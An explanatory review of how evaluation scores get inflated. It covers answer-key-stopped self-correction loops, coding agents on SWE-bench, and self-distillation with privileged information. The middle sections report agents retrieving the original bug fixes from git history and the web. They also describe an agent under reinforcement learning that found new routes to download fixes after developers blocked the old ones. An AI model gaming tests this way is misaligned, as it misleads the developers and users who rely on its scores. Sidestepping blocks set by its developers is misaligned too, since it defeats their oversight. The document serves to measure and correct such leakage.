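Newer models do better at correcting themselves, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without an answer key. The largest gains were on SAT problems, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, and on average revision removed about two thirds of the models'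 errors. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of SAT problems.

Gains were smaller and less regular where answers are harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its score fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. If the loop had stopped whenever the answer key marked an answer correct, the same answers would have scored 47.75 per cent, and the score would have appeared to rise by 12.75 points instead of falling by 0.5. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of responses, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

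Some models now correct errors before giving their first answer. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), when researchers planted errors in the written reasoning of R1 models on school mathematics problems, the models still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases without correcting the error in the text. Such models may gain less from a retry loop.

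In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a model's ability to repair an answer separately from its ability to notice that the answer needs repair. Their method has the model write its reasoning in distinct steps, find the first wrong step and start again from there. When the answer key was used to identify wrong answers, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 per cent. When the model had to judge its own answers, the loop made 10.9 per cent of the right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, the loop lowers the score of any model whose initial accuracy is above about 36 per cent.

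Samanta and colleagues then added a rule that returns the system to its first answer if the model reports an error but cannot find the faulty step, or if attempts run out. With this rule, which needs no answer key when it runs, the loop fixed more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round. But they used the key to find which exits spoiled the most answers, apparently on the same problems, so a test on new problems would be stronger evidence.

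### The best of three boxes

A harness can also let the loop run to its end and then use the answer key to pick the best step. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) studied a model that draws a box around an object described in words, such as a particular zebra in a photograph. The harness shows the model the image with the box drawn on it, and the model revises the box. This happens twice. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

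Tripathy and Krishnan trained the model on examples of corrections, then trained a second version further by reinforcement learning. They scored both on 505 images, first by taking whichever of the three boxes best matched the true one, then by rules that a real system could run. The untrained model, drawing one box, scored 0.796.

| Rule for choosing the box | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning |
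|---|---|---|
| Take the first box | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| Take the last box | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Stop when two successive boxes overlap by at least 90 per cent | 0.644 | 0.756 |
| Stop when the box hardly moves | 0.685 | 0.756 |
| Stop when the model is at least 50 per cent confident in the box | 0.693 | 0.756 |
| Stop when the model is at least 90 per cent confident in the box | 0.667 | 0.747 |
| Take the box in which the model is most confident | 0.723 | 0.762 |
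| Take the best box according to the key | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Revision appears to gain 2.4 points, about 12 images, when measured by the best-box score, but every usable rule that lets the model revise does worse than taking its first box. In an earlier version of the paper, Tripathy and Krishnan reported only best-box scores and concluded that the method worked. They changed their conclusion after scoring the same boxes with usable rules.

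The rules fail because nothing available to the system shows which box is best. The model's confidence correlated only weakly (about 0.23) with how well a box matched the true one. Even drawing the true box on the image before a revision barely improved the next box. The study covers one small model and two revisions, so a larger model or a separately trained checker might do better.

### A peak so far and a peak in hindsight

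Choosing an earlier step is legitimate if the choice uses only scores that are already available. Unlike a trader, who cannot sell at yesterday's high, a developer can go back to yesterday's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of choice. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems in ten consecutive rounds of up to 20 steps. Within a round, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt tended to rise and then collapse, with most of the fall in a single step.

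Ordinary training ended at 11.8 per cent. The highest score at any step was 37.8 per cent, but identifying that step requires the complete record. Lin also replayed the record with an early-stopping rule, which ends a round after three declines in a row and keeps the best checkpoint so far. This rule uses only past scores and reached 34.2 per cent.

That figure is probably still too high. Lin simulated the rule on rounds that had continued past the stopping point, so later rounds did not start from the checkpoints the rule would have kept. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be inflated by luck. If ten checkpoints all truly solve 30 per cent of problems, and a developer scores each on a different set of 50, the best will score about 40 per cent on average. A developer can remove this second bias by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new problems.

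Lin also trained models using a rule of this kind. The rule started each round from the previous round's peak checkpoint and, within limits, ran it for three steps more than the previous round had needed to reach that peak. Three runs ended at 22.2 per cent on average, well above ordinary training but far below the 34.2 per cent in the simulation. The hindsight maximum in those runs was 49.0 per cent, so reporting it would more than double the rule's actual result.

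### Pass@k and best-of-N

Researchers have a standard name for the score that a key-stopped loop produces. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by making N attempts at each problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the N are all wrong. With 3 right answers in 10 attempts and k = 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 is about 53 per cent. A loop that stops on the key within k attempts succeeds exactly when one of them is right. The 93.6 per cent in the first example is therefore a pass@3 score, and the error lies in presenting it as the accuracy of the answer that the agent would submit.

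In best-of-N selection, the model makes N attempts and the system submits one, so the result depends on how the system chooses. Brown and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one attempt was right for 98.44 per cent of problems, over 15 points more than with 100 attempts. When a majority vote or a trained scoring model picked the answer, the same increase in attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly by at most 0.91 points, from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

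Real attempts are also less independent than the 60 per cent example assumes. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same model solves these problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The success rates measured for each problem imply that ten attempts would solve only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

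### When the check will be there in use

Many tasks come with a way to check the answer, and a loop can legitimately stop on that check. A programmer may have tests that the code must pass, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof. If the same check will run when a real user needs the answer, stopping on it uses only information the agent will have then, and the higher score is real. Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback of this kind.

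The user would need to have the same check, though. Brown and colleagues raised the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250, but the same tests identified a successful attempt and graded it. The 56 per cent therefore applies in real use only for a developer who already has equally good tests for the bug.

A check available in use can also be wrong. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the check accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar shows that with up to N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is

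(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the model that is right 60 per cent of the time is checked by tests that pass every right answer and one in five wrong answers. With up to three attempts, it now returns a right answer 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent when the answer key decides when to stop. More attempts cannot raise this above 88.2 per cent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when wrong answers that pass the tests are penalised, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

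An answer-key run is useful even if the model will have no such check in real use, as long as the researcher labels the result as an upper bound. It shows whether the model fails to produce a right answer or produces one but fails to recognise it. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) do this in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, with models that apply the same layers repeatedly and can change their answer with each pass. They report the accuracy with the best number of passes for each problem, state that choosing this number requires the correct answer, and also report the accuracy with the real stopping rule.

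The ranking of two methods can reverse when they use their real stopping rules instead of the answer key. On a task of copying long sequences, one training method scored 68.7 per cent and another 55.9 when the key determined the number of passes. With their real stopping rules, the first scored 43.8 and the second 54.4, so a developer who saw only the upper bounds from the answer key would have picked the worse method.

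### Reporting the loop

The main result should be the score of the answer the system would submit in use, under a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer key. Tripathy and Krishnan propose reporting three scores: the first answer's, the best usable rule's, and the score with the key. The gap between the last two shows how much of the apparent gain the system couldn't achieve without the key. They also ask researchers to fix the list of stopping rules in advance, because trying many rules on the test questions and reporting the best one uses the key to choose the rule. Choosing the rule on separate questions avoids this.

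The report should also state how many attempts each figure used and what information ended the loop. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of model calls, for example through a majority vote. For the model in the first example, an accurate description is "60 per cent on submission, 93.6 per cent pass@3 with the answer key" rather than "93.6 per cent after self-correction".

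## Coding agents tested on bugs that have already been fixed

In a retry loop, the agent gets information from the answer key only through the decision to stop or continue. On many coding benchmarks, the agent can find the whole answer, because each task is a real bug that a programmer has already fixed, and the fix is public.

The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, which came out in 2023. It uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each resolved by a later change that came with new tests. The agent gets the bug report and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the harness then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, along with tests that should pass both before and after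 the change. The agent solves the task only if all the tests pass.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected from the 2,294 in the original SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks.

In these tasks, decision time is the moment before the original fix. The information set contains the old code, and its history and documentation up to then. Later tests can properly be used to score the agent, as a later price can be used to score a trade, but letting the agent see the fix is a leak.

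### Where an agent can find the fix

Most projects keep their code in Git, a system that stores each saved change as a commit. Setting the visible files back to an old state does not delete the later commits, so the fix may still be on the agent's disk. The project's public website also has the fix, often with a discussion. The installed software may include a newer version of the program. The model's training data may also contain the fix, as it may contain market outcomes.

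Even a small clue can prompt an agent to look for an existing fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test machine had a newer version of jq, in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug, and this pushed it towards looking for the fix.

Whether looking up a fix is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Programmers read old commits and documentation all the time, and someone running an outdated program would want an agent to find the official fix. But people usually read a SWE-bench score as an estimate of how well an agent will repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls the problem solution contamination. Testing only on bugs newer than the model does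 not rule it out.

### Later commits in SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, Jacob Kahn posted a report titled *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation* on SWE-bench's GitHub page. Agents were reading later commits that contained the fix, as Gui recounts in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). The maintainers already had code to remove this later history, but it had missed some. They then rebuilt the agents' environments to exclude future commits, and did more cleaning in early 2026.

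The maintainers thought the loophole had affected very few runs, though their search was quick. CAISI reached a similar view after examining its own logs with an automated tool and checking the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had looked at some later commits, but CAISI found no case of it reading the official fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 had used the web to read a newer version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks. On this evidence, the loophole had little effect on the scores of 2025 models.

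### Cursor's audit

Newer models retrieve fixes far more often. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, published an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at the model's maximum effort setting. Cursor also makes a competing model, Composer. An automated auditor read 731 records of the agent's work, without being told which attempts had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent of all attempts and in the project's history in 9 per cent. Cursor used copies of the environments from before the maintainers' repair. Among successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent.

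Jain and colleagues at Cursor then reran the test with the history removed and web access limited to a list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, the largest drop in the study.

The agent's score fell only from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent in the sealed test, although 63 per cent of its original solutions were retrieved fixes. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, and bugs that the agent solved by itself accounted for the other 32. Assuming that it solved those bugs again in the sealed test, it also solved about three quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had previously looked up.

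Cursor also tested more models on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 scores almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but 6 points higher in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions came from whatever the seal removed. Sealing the harness also moves Composer 2.5 from nearly 3 points above Opus 4.6 to more than 4 points below it.

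### How much of the fall is leakage

Besides the fixes, the seal cut off online documentation, discussions of similar problems and the project's history from before the bug, all of which a programmer could properly use. Some of the fall could therefore come from the loss of legitimate help.

The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this part is small, since its score fell by less than a point on both benchmarks when it lost the same access. That isn't conclusive, because a newer model may also be better at using documentation.

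Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, varying web access and the agent's instructions separately. They first removed later commits from the environments. Half of the runs used an ordinary prompt, and the other half added an instruction to work only from the project provided, without looking up or recalling the original fix. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three attempts at each.

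| Model | Ordinary prompt, web open | Ordinary prompt, web closed | Added instruction, web open | Added instruction, web closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |

Cutting off web access lowered scores by 9 to 13 points with the ordinary prompt, but made almost no difference with the added instruction. An agent told to work only from the project provided may also have stopped reading documentation online, so the last two columns are weak evidence that documentation did not help and that leakage caused the whole fall.

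DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks that Ludwig and colleagues also used, gives a better estimate of how much agents lose without documentation, because there was much less for them to find. Closing the web lowered scores there by 1.5 to 4.4 points with the ordinary prompt. Some of that drop may still reflect leakage, since agents had used a shortcut to help solve 3 to 8 per cent of the tasks. Chance also affects the scores. With the added instruction, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 5 points higher after the web was closed, for no obvious reason. If documentation is about as useful on both benchmarks, most of the 9 to 13 points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual had come from retrieved fixes, and perhaps a few from documentation.

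Ludwig and colleagues did not test SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are harder, so agents may need documentation more, and losing it could account for a larger share of Composer's 20.7-point fall than of the falls in the table.

According to Gui, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a September 2026 revision of the benchmark, removes leftover commits, hidden tests and revealing metadata. An agent fixing a new bug would have none of these, so removing them doesn't take away any legitimate help.

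With the ordinary prompt and the web open, agents tried some kind of shortcut in 61 to 90 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual. The added instruction reduced this to 10 to 14 per cent. The three language models under test also served as the panel that judged the attempts, though human reviewers agreed with the panel on 87.8 per cent of the attempts they checked. Many agents may simply never have been told not to look up the fix. Ludwig and colleagues still regard an instruction as an addition to a sealed environment, not a substitute for one, because it does not stop every attempt.

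### Training on the same kind of task

Developers also use old bugs to train agents, using the same set-up with the test result as the reward. An agent that copies the original fix passes the tests and earns the full reward, so training makes copying more likely.

Suppose an agent working on a hard bug passes the tests 20 per cent of the time when it works out its own fix and 90 per cent of the time when it looks for the original fix. If it does each in half of its attempts, its average reward is 0.55. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with this average. Attempts that look for the original fix score 0.35 above it on average, and the others score 0.35 below, so training makes the agent look for the original more often. On an easy bug, where both approaches succeed 90 per cent of the time, training favours neither. Learning to look for the original fix doesn't help the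 agent with a new bug, because no fix exists yet.

This happened while the Qwen Team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, was training a coding model. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team first removed later commits and the links from each project to its online copy. As reinforcement learning went on and the model became more capable, it learned other ways to reach the original project and retrieve the fix. The team believed nobody had reported this before.

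They kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation. But they blocked any action that combined a link to a code repository with a download command, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading some of the agent's records, they concluded that the rule had effectively ended the behaviour. With the rule in place, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 during training. The agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified could no longer come from fixes downloaded in this way, though such a rule covers only the routes its designers know about.

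*Maco-RL* (2026) also reports that, in both training and testing, agents took fixes from the project's history or working code from leftover copies of the same program. The developers removed the history and the copies.

An agent trained this way may keep looking for existing fixes even when none are available. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, in an environment with no later commits and no network access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in leaky training environments. The Qwen Team's experience makes that plausible, but Gui did not observe the training, and a stuck agent has an obvious reason to search regardless of its training.

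The exception was Opus 4.8, which made no attempt that Gui counts as cheating. Gui concludes that the problem reported in earlier Claude models has gone away in recent ones. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model retrieved the fix in more than half of its attempts. However, Gui's agents could read files but not change them, and had different instructions from Cursor's. Jain notes that prompts strongly affect how often agents look for the fix, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping made it look more often. A low rate in one harness is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

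### Fixes that the model remembers

Sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from using a fix it learned in training. Ludwig and colleagues count it as cheating if the agent writes code from memory, but Gui considers recall honest because the model had the knowledge before the task began. Either way, a model that remembers the fix for an old bug will score higher on that bug than on a new one of equal difficulty.

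OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have given hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

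Remembering the original fix helps most when the tests check details missing from the bug report. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one, the tests call a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. An agent could repair the bug correctly and still fail, because to pass it would have to know a name that did not exist at decision time.

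GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization and no complete fix. Cursor's audit a few months later showed that a fix that is harder to remember can be just as easy to look up.

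The effect of memory on scores is hard to measure. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models could name the faulty file from the bug report alone in up to 76 per cent of cases. Some of those answers may be good guesses, because bug reports often mention the part of the program that failed.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, went further by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite", for example), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing their behavior. This left essentially the same bug to fix, but a model could no longer match it to text it had been trained on. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change.

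Scores on the older tasks probably fell because the disguise hid familiar code, rather than because it made the code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked this by applying the disguise to bugs from after the models' release. It did not lower the scores on those bugs, although the agents needed more steps.

The disguise also hides legitimate knowledge of a project. Someone who works on Django wants an agent that is familiar with how Django names and arranges things. In a separate test, each model, without access to the code, recalled details of the actual change or its tests for more than 18 per cent of tasks. For more than 65 per cent, it recalled at least one specific detail that the prompt had not mentioned, such as which file the fix had changed. The 6 to 14 points reflect both knowledge of the project and knowledge that came from the fix, and only the latter is look-ahead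 leakage.

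## Training with a teacher that has seen the answer

A coding agent that copies the original fix has found an answer it was not supposed to have. Developers also provide answers on purpose during training, but to a teacher rather than to the model they are training. Researchers call information privileged when the teacher has it during training but the trained model, or student, never has it in use. The student still decides only from what it can see, so it passes the two-histories test. But the teacher may train the student to behave in ways that make sense only to someone who knows the answer.

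### How on-policy self-distillation works

Distillation trains a student to match a teacher's predictions, and the teacher is usually a larger model. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a cheaper version, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has also read a worked solution. "On-policy" means that training uses text the student wrote itself. Robert and Qader (2026), in their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the procedure for each problem:

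1. The student reads the problem and writes a response, of up to 1,024 tokens in the original method.
2. The teacher reads the problem and the solution but writes nothing. At each position in the student's response, it gives a probability for every possible next token, given what the student had written so far.
3. The training program measures how far the student's own probabilities at that position are from the teacher's.
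4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The teacher stays as it was.

In symbols, let c be the solution, N the length of the response, and hₙ the problem together with the student's first n − 1 tokens. If p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, the loss that training reduces is

L = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ p_T(v | hₙ, c) log [ p_T(v | hₙ, c) / p_S(v | hₙ) ].

The inner sum, over all possible tokens v, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. The original method also caps each token's contribution at 0.05 so that a few tokens cannot dominate. If the student gives "wait" a 30 per cent chance at some point and the teacher gives it 5 per cent, training makes "wait" less likely there.

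SDPO, a related method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), can instead give the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from running its code.

The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole response, so training takes little compute. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 50 steps. Self-distillation raised its score on contest mathematics from 34.0 to 38.0 per cent in 0.66 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning reached 37.1 per cent in 114 hours. On a model with 4 billion parameters, self-distillation made a similar saving in GPU time but lowered the score from 62.3 to 60.1 per cent.

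### The imitation gap

A teacher can act well on information that its student cannot see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of doors. Suppose there are four. One has a code lock and hides a prize of 1. The other three are unlocked and hide one prize of 2 and two losses of 2, shuffled at random every time.

A teacher that knows which door hides the prize of 2 always opens that door and earns 2. The student sees three identical doors and a teacher that opens each a third of the time. It learns to pick a door at random, which earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. Someone who cannot see behind the doors does best to learn the code and earn 1 every time, but the teacher never uses the lock. Switching to reinforcement learning afterwards may not help, because the student would have to find a long code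 by chance.

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns the teacher's average behaviour across all situations that look the same to the student.

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove the equivalent result for self-distillation. Let q be the teacher's probabilities, and let q̄ be their average over everything the teacher might know when the student has seen h. Leaving out the cap, the average loss splits into two parts:

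average KL(q ‖ q̄) + average KL(q̄ ‖ p_S).

The left-hand part measures how much the teacher's choices vary with information missing from h. No student can reduce it, so training can only move the student towards q̄.

The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, unlike the location of a prize behind a door, so a good enough student could work it out and agree with the teacher for the right reason. But a student can also agree by memorising which answer belongs to which training problem. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the useful part of the teaching dominates early in training, and scores rise quickly. As the student approaches the teacher's average behaviour, the part specific to each answer dominates instead and pushes the student to memorise. This resembles the trader that trained repeatedly on one recorded price path.

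### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues also construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds and the student learns nothing. A response consists of T bits and is correct only if all the bits are equal. The student chooses each bit by a fair coin flip. Two of the 2ᵀ possible responses are correct, so the student succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which is 1 in 512 for T = 10.

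The teacher sees the student's finished response and recommends the last bit of that response at every position. A teacher writing its own response with that information would succeed every time. If the last bit is 1, for example, it would write ten 1s.

If T = 2 and the student wrote 0 first, its second bit was also 0 half the time, and the teacher then recommends 0 for that position. Otherwise the second bit was 1, and the teacher recommends 1. The average recommendation is 50–50, which is what the student does already. The same holds at every position for any T, because the last bit is independent of all the bits before it. Apart from random fluctuations, distillation therefore does not change the student. Without the cap, the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69 per bit, however long training goes on.

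The task doesn't require knowledge of the future, because a student that repeats its own first bit is always right. Reinforcement learning could find this rule by rewarding the rare responses that are all 0s or all 1s. The teacher fails because it coordinates its choices using a bit that the student can't see yet.

A teacher's success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that its student will improve. Feng and colleagues show that improvement requires the average of the teacher's recommendations to raise the chance of success when the student continues alone. Their method, PAST, aims for this by training the teacher as well. On failed responses, the teacher learns to find successful continuations close to what the student would write, and on correct ones it learns to leave the student's probabilities unchanged.

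PAST was tested on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and three sets of contest problems. The model's average score was 38.6 per cent before training, 42.8 after standard self-distillation and 48.4 after PAST. Showing the teacher the student's finished response without training the teacher raised the standard method's score by only 0.6 points, which is consistent with the equal-bits example. A single run with a larger model gained less than a point.

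### How much the answer contributes

If students learn from the solution, replacing it with something irrelevant should remove the benefit. Li and colleagues tried this on five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models, in percentage points.

| What the teacher saw | Student responses of up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
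| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the teacher the full solution helped slightly with short responses and not at all with longer ones. Showing it only the correct answer did more harm than showing it an irrelevant solution. Wrong answers worked about as well as right ones. On one set of problems, the smallest of the five models scored 39.9 per cent after training with correct answers, and 42.2 and 40.8 per cent with two kinds of wrong answer, differences that could easily be due to chance.

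*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Showing the teacher the full solution raised the scores of models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by 8.0, 3.2 and 4.5 points. Showing it only the answer worked about as well on the two larger models. Short hints that contained neither the answer nor any worked steps did better still, by 1.4 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

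These figures use the best of eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each contest with the answer key, so they probably overstate the gains over the untrained models. The comparison between hints and full solutions is more reliable, because two of the three kinds of hint kept their average advantage on the larger models over three repeated runs, including when the score came from a checkpoint fixed in advance.

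A difference in set-up may explain why showing the teacher only the answer hurt in one study and helped in the other. Many recent models can answer directly or use a thinking mode, in which they first write out long exploratory reasoning. Li and colleagues put the teacher and the student in the same mode, but Tian and colleagues used a teacher in thinking mode and a student that answered directly. Their teacher therefore had an advantage besides the answer.

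Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the benefit of the teacher's thinking from that of its extra information by also training with a thinking teacher that saw only the problem. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points from this teacher, 1.7 from one also shown a wrong answer, 2.4 from one shown the complete reasoning and 3.1 from one shown a polished solution. Even the polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over the problem alone was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of information tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end every version compared scored below the untrained model.

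Showing the teacher the solution can even make its students worse. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) also used thinking teachers, and tested students that answered directly. Students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion.

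They also found that the solution helps a teacher less than one would expect, because it does not reliably help the teacher find where a student went wrong, which is what a student most needs from a teacher. On problems that a model had failed twelve times, its accuracy rose from at most 3 per cent to between 41 and 64 per cent when it could read the solution. But when they asked it to judge unfinished student responses that contained an error, it noticed the error in only 13 to 25.5 per cent of them.

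### Answers that remove useful hesitation

A detailed solution can also teach a student to stop checking its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

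| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Solution with the full reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has seen the answer has little reason to write "wait", a word that often comes just before a model without the answer finds a mistake and tries something else.

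Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided responses lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while training on those written with the solution lowered it to 20.2 per cent. On-policy training with SDPO and the full solution lowered the AIME score by about 40 per cent, and the drop was smaller when the reasoning was left out of the solution.

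The guided responses were also much shorter, so brevity might have caused the harm. To test the role of doubt, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning, and scores fell again, but by less. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the test does not fully separate the two explanations. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which no model saw an answer. Two models were trained on correct reasoning they had written themselves under an instruction not to express doubt. One model's score fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the other's fell from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent.

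Lost hesitation probably explains only part of the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that teachers discouraged hesitation words both in the set-up where training helped and in the one where it hurt. Relaxing the training loss at those words barely changed how often students used them.

### Where a better-informed teacher helps

Hesitation matters less when the test resembles the training problems. SDPO did well on the chemistry questions, where training and test used the same six question types. Kim and colleagues found that students trained with SDPO on up to 128 mathematics problems quickly learned to solve them in responses as little as an eighth as long. These students did worse on new contest problems, and the drop was larger for those trained on fewer problems.

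*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that richer information leaves thinking models with fewer points at which their reasoning can change direction, but hardly changes models trained only to follow instructions.

Robert and Qader take a more general rule from robotics, which is that privileged information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it will see once it is in use. In *Learning by Cheating*, a driving program learned with access to the exact layout of the scene, then taught a second program that had only a camera. This worked because a camera image shows most of what the teacher knew. The prize behind a door does not meet this condition, because nothing the student sees indicates where the prize is.

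Hints are often easier to reconstruct than answers. Robert and Qader describe a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 63.0 per cent on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 per cent when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 per cent when the teacher had hints for each step that did not carry out the work.

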